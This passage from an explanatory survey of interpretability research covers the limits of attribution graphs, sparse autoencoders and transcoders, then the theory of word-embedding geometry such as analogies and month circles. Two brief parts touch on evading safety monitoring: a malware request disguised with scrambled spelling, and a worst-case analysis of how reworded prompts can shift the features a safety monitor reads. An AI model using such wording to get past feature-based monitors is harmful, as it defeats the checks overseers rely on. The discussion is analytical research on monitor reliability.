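Part of the loss comes from the transcoder, whose normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent for Haiku and 11.5 percent for a smaller 18-layer research model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of the smaller model's MLPs with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half the cases, though they had made the test harder by leaving out tokens that the model predicted with more than 80 percent confidence. In one example graph, features supplied 80 percent of the input to the important nodes, weighted by influence, but only 61 percent of the influence on the output traced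 back to the prompt's words. The rest started at error terms, which nobody can interpret. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, error terms made up almost the entire graph over the scrambled words.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular words. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model writes "Sally" because the name occurred earlier, but not why it attended to that name, which is the interesting part. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph starts from features that already mark B as correct and omits how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The graphs also show only active features, although a computation can depend on keeping a feature inactive.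 Haiku, for instance, has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress.

The features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders captured more of the computation, but their features were more specialised.

### What the Dallas experiment supports

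The swap is evidence that an internal representation of the state helps determine which capital Haiku names on this prompt. Studying outputs alone could not support this causal claim. If Haiku had only memorised the sentence, replacing its representation of Texas with one of California should not have made it name California's capital.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about other prompts. The Oakland graph had the same shape, but Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and say they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. They found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the rhyming poems they examined. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word.

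Arithmetic is a rare case where researchers can check every input. Ameisen and colleagues plotted features over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, some estimating the size of the answer and another working out its last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The account predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always the exact result.

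The researchers studied only one set of weights, so their evidence doesn't extend to other training runs. It also doesn't explain why the two-step mechanism arose. The training data may have contained too many city-and-state combinations to memorise, or the architecture may favour such steps. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by changing activations in a finished model. They would need to change the training and repeat the analysis, or derive the result from the loss.

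### Interpretable features in random networks

A more basic worry is that the features may reveal little about what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models, and on several randomised copies of each. They replaced all the weights in one copy with random numbers of the same mean and variance, randomised everything except the trained embeddings in another, and used the weights from before training in a third. As a control, they gave the trained model random vectors in place of its embeddings, drawing a new vector each time a word appeared.

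They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model write an explanation of each. They then gave that model texts with some tokens marked and had it predict, from the explanation alone, whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model they tested, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones.

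One possible reason is that random weights preserve sparse structure already present in the inputs. Suppose each input vector is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz. A random weight matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. The feature directions change, but the list z of active features stays the same, so an autoencoder can still find them. For example, a random network still gives "Dallas" a consistent vector, and a feature that responds only to that word is easy to explain. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random nonlinear layers can also make activations sparser than their inputs, but they do not settle which effect matters more.

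Their paper also contains much of the defence of sparse autoencoders. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, only that a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation. They found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found far more meaningful features in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones.

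The result seriously weakens any claim that rests only on how well a language model can explain the features. It matters less for the Dallas experiment, because a random network would not be expected to answer "Austin", let alone switch to "Sacramento" when someone swaps the states.

### Different seeds, different features

If sparse autoencoders recovered a network's true features, two of them trained on the same activations should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of a 160-million-weight Pythia model. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Because feature order is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose paired features across the two autoencoders with an algorithm that maximizes total similarity.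 They counted a feature as shared if its input and output weights both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less).

Only 42 percent of the features met this standard. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Many of these were not obviously noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the loss. They conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features the model truly uses.

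Older autoencoders that penalize total activation agreed more than TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller autoencoders of the older type, had found over 90 percent overlap. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75 percent, but few features were near it. Many "stable" features reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group of "unstable" ones almost never did. To compare the groups' importance, the researchers switched off features from each, using four times as many unstable features because those are active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more harm, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The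 unstable features also tended to be more superficial. Automatic explanations mentioned a substring for 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of the stable ones.

The unstable features may still reflect something real. If part of the activations varies within a plane, any two non-parallel directions in the plane describe it equally well, and each run may settle on a different pair. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace of the unstable features in one run closely matched the subspace in another. This is the same kind of ambiguity as in the linear autoencoder, where the loss fixed the subspace but not the individual units. Some of the match would occur by chance, because the unstable features spread over roughly 60 percent of the dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture 60 percent of the variance of a typical direction.

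Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. A researcher who can do several training runs can therefore keep the reproducible features and treat the others with caution. The Haiku study used a single dictionary of 30 million features, and the effect of dictionary size that Paulo and Belrose measured suggests that many of those features would not reappear in a second run. The Sacramento result doesn't depend on whether they would, because it shows that a particular change to the activations has a particular effect, however one divides the change into features.

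### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. A common test is to remove everything else and check that the behaviour survives. More than one circuit can pass, as a small constructed network shows. It receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to report whether exactly one of them is 1. It has four units:

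h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(a + b), h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1),

where ReLU, as before, sets negative values to zero. The network answers yes if ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄) is above ¼.

Suppose a researcher removes h₃ and h₄. The remaining sum is ½ when exactly one input is 1 and zero otherwise, so all four answers are still correct. The researcher concludes that the network checks whether one input is larger than the other. A colleague removes h₁ and h₂ instead, also gets four correct answers, and concludes that the network counts the ones and cancels the count when it reaches two. Each circuit gives the correct answers alone but leaves out half of what the network does. The opposite test, removing a circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears, would suggest that neither pair matters.

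In this example, a finer measurement solves the problem. Removing either pair reduces the output from 1 to ½, which shows that both contribute. The two circuits also give different outputs on inputs outside the original four. If both inputs are 2, h₁ + h₂ is 0 and h₃ − 2h₄ is −2.

Ameisen and colleagues encountered a similar ambiguity in a language model. They traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" once with their cross-layer transcoder and once with a separate transcoder for each layer. The per-layer graph contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer graph merged into features at layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. They acknowledge that if the model really contains this loop, their preferred method misrepresents it. They also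 cite Miller and colleagues, who found that scores for how faithfully a circuit reproduces a model depend heavily on small details of the ablation.

Defenders can reply that models often use several mechanisms at once, and that an attribution graph can show them side by side, as it did with the two routes from Dallas to Austin. Ameisen and colleagues also argue that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the model could manage without it. Competing graphs also imply different results that can be tested. If the Copenhagen–Denmark loop exists, suppressing "Denmark" in an early layer should weaken "Copenhagen" in later ones. But most interventions in the Haiku study were too coarse to settle such questions, because they changed whole groups of features and checked only the direction of the effect. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the replacement model and the real model,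 the responses were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over more layers.

### Worst cases and formal bounds

Experiments like these sample a few inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) instead ask how much the most active features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five open models can change, in the worst case, when a sentence is altered but keeps its meaning.

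They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose an ambiguous word in each, and replaced earlier words with synonyms or had a language model rephrase the text. They recorded the activations at the chosen word in every version and drew a box around them, running from the lowest to the highest value in each coordinate. They then searched the box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from those of the original sentence. They compared the two sets using the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. If the sets share 10 of their 20 features, the index is 10/30, or 0.33.

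For the GPT-2 autoencoder, a box built from single-synonym changes reduced the index to 0.27 in the worst layer, equivalent to keeping eight or nine of the 20 features. Full rephrasing reduced it to 0.05, or about two features. Ladner and Althoff emphasise these results, which are the lowest in the study. The index was higher for the GPT-2 transcoder (0.70 for single synonyms and 0.38 for rephrasing) and for the autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B (0.62 and 0.33).

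The search also covers activations that no sentence produces. A box around two versions of a sentence in GPT-2, whose activations have 768 coordinates, can have 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, and only two of them are real activations. The paper's opening example has the same weakness. It concerns a request to "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment, for which four features about biology vanish from the top eight. They vanish at a point in the region around the paraphrases, found by a search designed to suppress those four features, although the example makes it appear that changing "someone" to "somebody" is enough. The example shows that such a point exists, but not that the reworded sentence would deceive anyone who monitors the features.

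The formal part of the paper puts limits on how far a replacement can deviate from the model. Ladner and Althoff call a transcoder δ-equivalent to an MLP if no coordinate of their outputs differs by more than δ anywhere in the box. To prove this, they calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 2, and after a ReLU between 0 and 2. Carrying such ranges through both networks gives a value of δ that is certainly large enough, while searching for bad points shows how large it must at least be. In GPT-2, both values grew in the later layers, so the growing gap isn't just an effect of cautious bounds. (Other researchers prove properties of the trained network itself, which is a separate line of work.)

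Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 with an extra loss term that penalises the size of the possible error over the whole box. The certified bound fell by about 90 percent, and the average number of active features dropped from 74 to 14, though reconstruction of the original sentences became slightly worse. In very small boxes, the retrained version had a weaker guarantee than the original, with a median bound of about 30 instead of 11. Even after retraining, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to always survive.

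They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changes its prediction of the next word for 21 percent of the single-synonym paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful set of features should change with it. A defender of circuit tracing could add that attribution graphs include error terms for each prompt and that researchers test the graphs on the real model. Ladner and Althoff object that correcting the replacement model separately for every prompt partly defeats the purpose of finding the real model's true mechanism.

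How much the lack of guarantees matters depends on the use. To explain one answer after the fact, researchers only need the features to be right for that prompt. This is a real weakness for a safety monitor that reads features to block dangerous requests, because the monitor has to work on untested wordings, including ones an attacker has chosen. Stronger bounds would not be enough, because a replacement can match the model's activations closely while its features have the wrong labels. As Ladner and Althoff note, it may also have no feature for something unsafe.

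### What it costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the computing needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two of Google's open models. For the version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, a transcoder with 2 million features would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. For the version with 9 billion weights, a transcoder with 5 million features would take about 3,844 hours, or 160 days. Researchers split the training across many chips and can reuse the trained transcoder for any number of prompts. Haiku's largest transcoder had six times as many features as the larger Gemma transcoder and trained on about 16 billion tokens, compared with 3 billion in the Gemma estimate. Checking which features recur between random seeds requires several such training runs.

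Human labour is harder to spread. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable, and no automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes printing out the activations for the Dallas prompt and annotating them by hand over several days. In the addition study, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against every possible sum, and they found that they had made numerous mistakes when working from text examples alone. They had labelled one feature as representing any sum that ends in 5, when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. A concept such as "harmful request" has no complete table of inputs to check against.

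In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free software library that generates attribution graphs for popular open models, so other groups no longer need to write their own. But a transcoder is trained to imitate one particular model, so for a new model researchers have to train another one, label its features and repeat the interventions before they know whether the old findings hold for it too.

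## Can theory predict the geometry of words inside language models?

Many sparse autoencoder features change from one training run to the next, but some of the shapes that words form inside language models recur across models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues, who introduced word2vec, reported that subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a vector close to the embedding of "queen". Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Other researchers found that years of history lie along a curve that ripples through several dimensions. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations.

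These models differ in size and design, so the cause is probably something they share, and the obvious candidate is their training text. Theorists have explored this idea using word2vec, which is simple enough to solve mathematically and shows the same shapes.

### What word2vec minimises

Word2vec learns one vector for each word and has no further layers. The training program collects pairs of words that occur near each other in a text and, for comparison, draws pairs of words independently at random. The loss is low when the inner product of the two words' vectors is large for real pairs and negative for random pairs.

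Let P_ij be the probability that a real pair consists of words i and j, P_iP_j the probability of drawing the same two words by chance, and m_ij = w_i·w_j the inner product of their vectors. Leaving out some weighting factors, the population loss is

L = Σ [ P_ij log(1 + e^(−m_ij)) + P_iP_j log(1 + e^(m_ij)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of words. The text enters only through the pair frequencies. Two texts with the same frequencies have the same loss, even if one of them is nonsense.

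Levy and Goldberg found the minimum in 2014. If every m_ij can vary freely, setting the derivative to zero gives e^(m_ij) = P_ij/(P_iP_j), so

m_ij = log( P_ij / P_iP_j ).

This quantity is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, and log 3 ≈ 1.10 if they occur together three times that often.

But the inner products cannot vary freely. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has a PMI matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, while vectors with 200 dimensions can only produce matrices of rank 200 or less. The model can therefore only approximate the PMI matrix, and Levy and Goldberg's result does not specify which approximation it learns. The rank-200 matrix with the smallest squared distance from the PMI matrix is a poor guess, because PMI goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together. For such a pair, lowering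 m from −5 to −10 reduces log(1 + e^m) from 0.0067 to 0.00005, which barely changes the training loss. A least-squares fit to a target of −10 counts the same gap as a squared error of 25, so it uses most of its limited capacity on pairs that hardly affect word2vec's loss.

### Approximating the loss instead of the minimum

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, avoided the problem by simplifying the loss before looking for its minimum. For inner products near zero, a Taylor approximation gives

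log(1 + e^m) ≈ log 2 + m/2 + m²/8.

Substituting this into both terms of the loss, doubling the result and dropping the constant leaves, for each pair of words,

¼(P_ij + P_iP_j) m_ij² − (P_ij − P_iP_j) m_ij.

This is a quadratic in m_ij, so completing the square turns it into

¼(P_ij + P_iP_j)(m_ij − M_ij)² + constant, where M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j).

Each entry of the normalised co-occurrence matrix M is the difference between a word pair's actual frequency and the frequency expected by chance, divided by the average of the two. For ordinary pairs, this value is close to PMI. A pair that occurs three times as often as chance has M = 1, compared with a PMI of 1.10. For pairs that never occur together, M is −2 instead of PMI's minus infinity, so these pairs can no longer dominate a least-squares fit.

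One obstacle remains. The factor P_ij + P_iP_j gives frequent pairs more weight, and fitting a low-rank matrix with arbitrary weights is a problem with no known efficient solution. Karkada and colleagues therefore chose sampling weights that cancel the factor. This reduces the influence of words such as "the" and "and", much as the standard word2vec program does by skipping many occurrences of common words. If W is the matrix whose rows are the word vectors, the loss becomes

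L = ¼‖WWᵀ − M‖² + constant.

The Eckart-Young theorem, which also solves the linear autoencoder, gives the best d-dimensional embeddings. They use the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, and the k-th coordinate of word i is √λ_k times the i-th entry of the k-th eigenvector. As in contrastive learning, the embeddings are determined only up to a rotation, which does not change the distances and angles between words.

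Karkada and colleagues also worked out how the model changes during training. Starting from very small random weights, it learns the eigenvectors one at a time in order of eigenvalue, as deep linear networks do. A large model stopped early therefore has nearly the same embeddings as a smaller model trained to the end. Their argument for random starting weights discards small terms, and they leave a rigorous bound on these terms to future work.

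### How close the formula comes to word2vec

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 200-dimensional embeddings of the 10,000 most frequent words in 2 billion words of English Wikipedia. They scored the embeddings on the Google analogy set, which contains questions such as "France is to Paris as Japan is to what?" The answer is correct if the word nearest to Japan + Paris − France, excluding those three words, is "Tokyo". They also used the MEN test, which measures how well the inner products of the embeddings match people's rankings of how related two words are.

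| Embeddings | Google analogies | MEN correlation |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, trained | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Approximated loss, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| Top eigenvectors of M, calculated | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| PMI with negative entries set to zero, factorised | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| PMI, factorised | 8.4% | 0.448 |

The theories differ much more in their analogy scores than in their MEN scores, where truncated PMI does almost as well as the others. But two sets of embeddings could differ in content and still get the same score, so Karkada and colleagues also compared the principal components. In both word2vec and the approximated model, the words closest to the first component are personal names, those closest to the second concern government, and those closest to the third describe locations. A component about warfare comes eleventh in word2vec and tenth in the approximated model. By the hundredth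 component, people can't recognise a topic in either model. In the embeddings from truncated PMI, the first two components both consist of names.

Building and factorising M took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, while each training run for the benchmark took 12 hours.

The theory assumes small initial weights and gradient flow on the population loss, which Karkada and colleagues regard as technical conveniences. They regard its other two assumptions, the Taylor approximation and the special sampling weights, as real changes to word2vec. When they introduced these two changes separately, the Taylor approximation hardly affected the course of training, while the sampling weights were responsible for the clean separation between eigenvectors, which ordinary word2vec mixes slightly. The theory also uses one vector per word, whereas word2vec has a second vector for each word when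 it serves as context. The eigenvector formula is therefore proved only for the approximated model, and the evidence that it is accurate for word2vec itself is experimental, though strong.

### Why vector arithmetic solves analogies

The formula reduces a question about training to one about M, but it doesn't explain why the eigenvectors of M should place "queen" at king − man + woman. That placement depends on the statistics of the text. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) derived an exact condition on word co-occurrences under which an analogy holds, and *Analogies Explained* (2019) proved the linear relationship with explicit error terms. These results don't explain why real text should come close to meeting such conditions, or how many dimensions the embeddings need.

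Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, proposed a simple statistical model of text that represents each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, written as +1 or −1. Each attribute independently affects how often two words appear together. In the symmetric version, an attribute of strength s multiplies that frequency by 1 + s if the two words agree on it and by 1 − s if they differ.

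Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. If two words have attribute values a_k and b_k, their PMI is

constant + Σ γ_k a_k b_k, with γ_k = ½ log((1 + s_k)/(1 − s_k)).

Apart from the constant, this is the inner product of two vectors whose coordinates are the attributes, each multiplied by √γ_k. Before scaling, with the attributes in the order (royal, female), "king" is (+1, −1), "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (−1, +1). King − man + woman is (+1, +1), which is "queen". Scaling each coordinate by √γ_k preserves this equality, so in this model the analogy is exact whatever the strengths of the attributes.

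The model also explains why embeddings based on the logarithm do better than embeddings based on the plain ratio P_ij/(P_iP_j). With two attributes the ratio is

(1 + s₁a₁b₁)(1 + s₂a₂b₂) = 1 + s₁a₁b₁ + s₂a₂b₂ + s₁s₂(a₁a₂)(b₁b₂).

The last term adds a coordinate proportional to the product of the two attributes. This product is −1 for "king", +1 for "man", −1 for "woman" and +1 for "queen", so "king" − "man" + "woman" gives −3 instead of the +1 for "queen". If the attributes are weak, the extra coordinate has a small eigenvalue and low-dimensional embeddings leave it out. Korchinski and colleagues found that on Wikipedia, too, the logarithm always did better and kept its accuracy as dimensions were added.

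Analogies persist even when their own examples are removed from the text. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues showed that the relation between masculine and feminine words remains after removing every sentence that contains a pair such as "king" and "queen". The model explains this result. With eight attributes there are 256 words, and each has exactly one partner that differs only in gender. Removing all such pairs changes only one of the 256 entries in each row of the matrix. The other 255 still reflect the word's gender, so the leading eigenvectors barely change. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on the Wikipedia matrix for each family of analogies, and accuracy fell only slightly. In simulations with 12 attributes, the analogies persisted even when only 15 percent of the possible words existed and the co-occurrences were noisy.

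Real embeddings fall well short of the noiseless model, which solves every analogy. Karkada and colleagues found that the difference vectors within a family, such as "went" minus "going" for many verbs, behave like one shared direction plus random noise. Families with the strongest shared direction have the highest analogy scores. As dimensions are added, the noise grows and the predicted vector gets farther from the right word. The score can stay high anyway, because all the other words get farther away too. High benchmark accuracy therefore overstates how closely the embeddings form parallelograms. The attribute model also doesn't account for words with several meanings, such as "bank", or for attributes that form a hierarchy.

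### Why months form a circle

Yes-or-no attributes cannot describe the time of year. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start instead from the observation that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are. For example, January and February co-occur about as often as June and July. If this pattern held exactly, moving every month forward by one would leave the month-by-month part of M unchanged. They call this translation symmetry.

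Four seasons are enough to see what follows. Suppose the entry of M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the first row is (1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4), and each later row is the same list shifted one place to the right. The eigenvectors are

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9;
- (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 1 − 0.1 = 0.9;
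- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3.

The middle two are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year. To get the embeddings, scale each eigenvector to length one and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first eigenvector gives all seasons the same coordinate, which disappears when we subtract their average. What remains is

spring (0.67, 0, 0.27), summer (0, 0.67, −0.27), autumn (−0.67, 0, 0.27), winter (0, −0.67, −0.27).

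In the first two dimensions, the seasons lie in order on a circle of radius 0.67. In the third, they alternate 0.27 above and below the plane, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers had already seen this saddle shape in the months and named it after Pringles crisps.

The argument works for any number of evenly spaced words on a cycle. The eigenvectors are always sines and cosines, and the eigenvalues come from the Fourier transform of the function that relates co-occurrence to distance. But symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that the circle is the most prominent shape. If the entry were 0.4 for opposite seasons and 0.1 for neighbours, the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.2 and the circle 0.6. The first principal component would then separate spring and autumn from summer and winter. Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of months on Wikipedia falls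 off roughly exponentially with distance, which gives the slowest waves the largest eigenvalues.

### Years and maps

Years lie on a line with two ends rather than on a cycle. With the same exponential fall-off, the eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The two slowest waves bend the line into an open loop, and the faster ones add ripples. The theory predicts a particular looping curve for any two components plotted against each other, and embeddings trained on Wikipedia closely follow these curves. The embeddings deviate slightly around the two world wars, where the many articles about those years break the symmetry and put small kinks in the curves.

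The waves also explain why linear probes work. A slow wave rises over most of the period, so it gives a rough date, and each faster wave corrects the estimate, as in a Fourier series. For words evenly spaced on a cycle, Karkada and colleagues proved that the squared error of the best probe using the first r components eventually falls at least as fast as 1/r. On a two-dimensional map, the rate is 1/√r. For embeddings of the years from 1900 to 2020, the error fell as predicted on the data used to fit the probe.

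The 48 contiguous US states are not evenly spaced, so there is no formula for the eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the centres of two states and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The predicted patterns vary slowly across the map and resemble those in real embeddings. This test is looser because they chose the two parameters by eye, though they report that the patterns hardly depend on the choice.

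The theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute sizes. Its simple version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the real matrix's eigenvalues are negative.

### Months that never meet

If the circle came only from how often months occur together, removing that information should destroy it. The paper describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In practice, Karkada and colleagues edited the matrix, resetting every month–month entry to the value expected by chance. They then calculated 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the entries that had been erased. ("May" was left out of the calculation of the principal components, because it is also a verb.)

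The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August". Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough for the erased matrix to still produce a circle. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" produced no such order. Karkada and colleagues explain this with a model in which the time of year influences many words at once. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the erased entries stay a fixed 12-by-12 block, so their effect on the leading eigenvectors vanishes as the vocabulary grows.

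This result depends on the embeddings having few dimensions. With as many dimensions as words, they could reproduce every entry of the edited matrix, including the erasures. Compression forces the model to keep only patterns that many words share, such as the calendar. The result also limits what the seasons example can explain. That example correctly predicts the shape from the months' own co-occurrences, but in a real embedding most of the evidence for the shape comes from co-occurrences involving other words.

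### The match with large language models

Everything proved so far concerns word embeddings. To test whether the predictions also hold in language models, Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776" and recorded the activations at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years formed an open, rippled curve, much as predicted. The maps of US states also resembled the predictions, both in Gemma and in EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns whole sentences into vectors.

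The match for these language models is empirical, since no theorem shows that a transformer trained to predict the next token must represent months by the eigenvectors of M. Some of the deviations come from how a language model splits text into tokens. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar representations. One of its strongest components for the states mostly separates two-token names, such as "New York", from one-token names, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of the comparison. The theory also doesn't account for how language models use context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the model's representation of it moves towards its place on the circle from layer to layer, whereas a word embedding has a single vector for every meaning of the word.

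Two findings may help explain why pair statistics matter so much in a transformer. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work that found language models learn simple correlations between tokens before complex ones. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average behaviour of attention in real models correlates strongly with co-occurrence in the training text. This would let pair statistics influence every layer, but the evidence is a correlation rather than a derivation.

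Two groups have proved theorems about next-token prediction itself by simplifying the network instead. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) assume that the network can assign any vector to any context. The problem then becomes a matrix factorisation much like the one for word2vec. The matrix records which words ever follow which contexts, and its leading patterns correspond to broad concepts. In a small artificial dataset about organisms, the first pattern separates plants from animals and the second separates mammals from other animals.

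*Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) makes the same kind of assumption and comes closest to predicting the weekday circle. One of its examples is the prompt "Starting on Monday, when will you finish the project?" and its versions for the other six days. Suppose the correct probabilities for the answer shift by one day whenever the starting day does. Du and colleagues prove that, at the lowest loss, the inner product between the output vectors of two weekdays then depends only on the number of days between them. The vectors are therefore made of sines and cosines, as in the seasons example. Mistral 7B approximately shows this symmetry. But the theorem covers only the last layer and a handful of chosen words. It also assumes that the lower layers can produce whatever vectors the last one needs, so it leaves out how a transformer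 computes those vectors from the prompt.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theorem beyond symmetries that come from time and distance, to any finite group of symmetries and to continuous groups such as rotations. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. If none of a group's transformations changes the co-occurrence statistics, the embeddings are built from a fixed set of patterns that mathematicians have already worked out for that group. For shifts around a cycle, these patterns are sines and cosines.

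The first new case is the music of 371 chorales by Bach. The co-occurrence of the 24 major and minor chords stays roughly the same if one transposes all the chords or swaps major and minor by inversion. A matrix with exactly these symmetries accounts for 82 percent of the variation in the actual co-occurrence matrix. The embeddings calculated from the chorales matched the predicted positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The chorales are also a real example in which the leading pattern is a fast wave instead of the slowest one. The wave makes five full turns while the chords climb the twelve semitones of an octave. This places chords seven semitones apart next to each other, forming the circle of fifths familiar from music theory.

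The second case began when Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, found a map of the night sky inside most of the language models they examined, which had around 100 billion weights. A decoder could recover the positions of stars and constellations on the celestial sphere with a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees. If how often two stars co-occur depends only on the angle between them, the theorem of Storan and colleagues predicts a sphere together with finer patterns called spherical harmonics, the counterpart of the faster waves on a circle. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found these patterns, in the predicted order, in five of the seven models.

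This is weaker support for the theory than it may seem. Nobody has the co-occurrence matrix of the models' training data, so Storan and colleagues used the inner products of the activations in its place. They showed that these inner products depend largely on the angle between two stars, and the harmonics follow from that by mathematics alone. The evidence for a link to text comes from four stargazing guides totalling 131,000 words. Embeddings calculated from the guides matched the true positions with a cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 for the activations of one large model. But Storan and colleagues selected the four guides from 24 astronomy books because the co-occurrences in them correlated with position in the sky. A general sample of Wikipedia, 130 times as large, showed no such correlation. They argue that 32 to 64 times as much text of the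 right kind would be enough to match the language model, which is plausible but untested. They also state that applying their theorems to activations "rests on an empirical premise".

### Does the model use the circle?

Even a perfect prediction of where the months lie would not show how a language model uses those positions. Engels and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. They also concluded that the circles represent time as continuous. Two later intervention studies complicate these claims.

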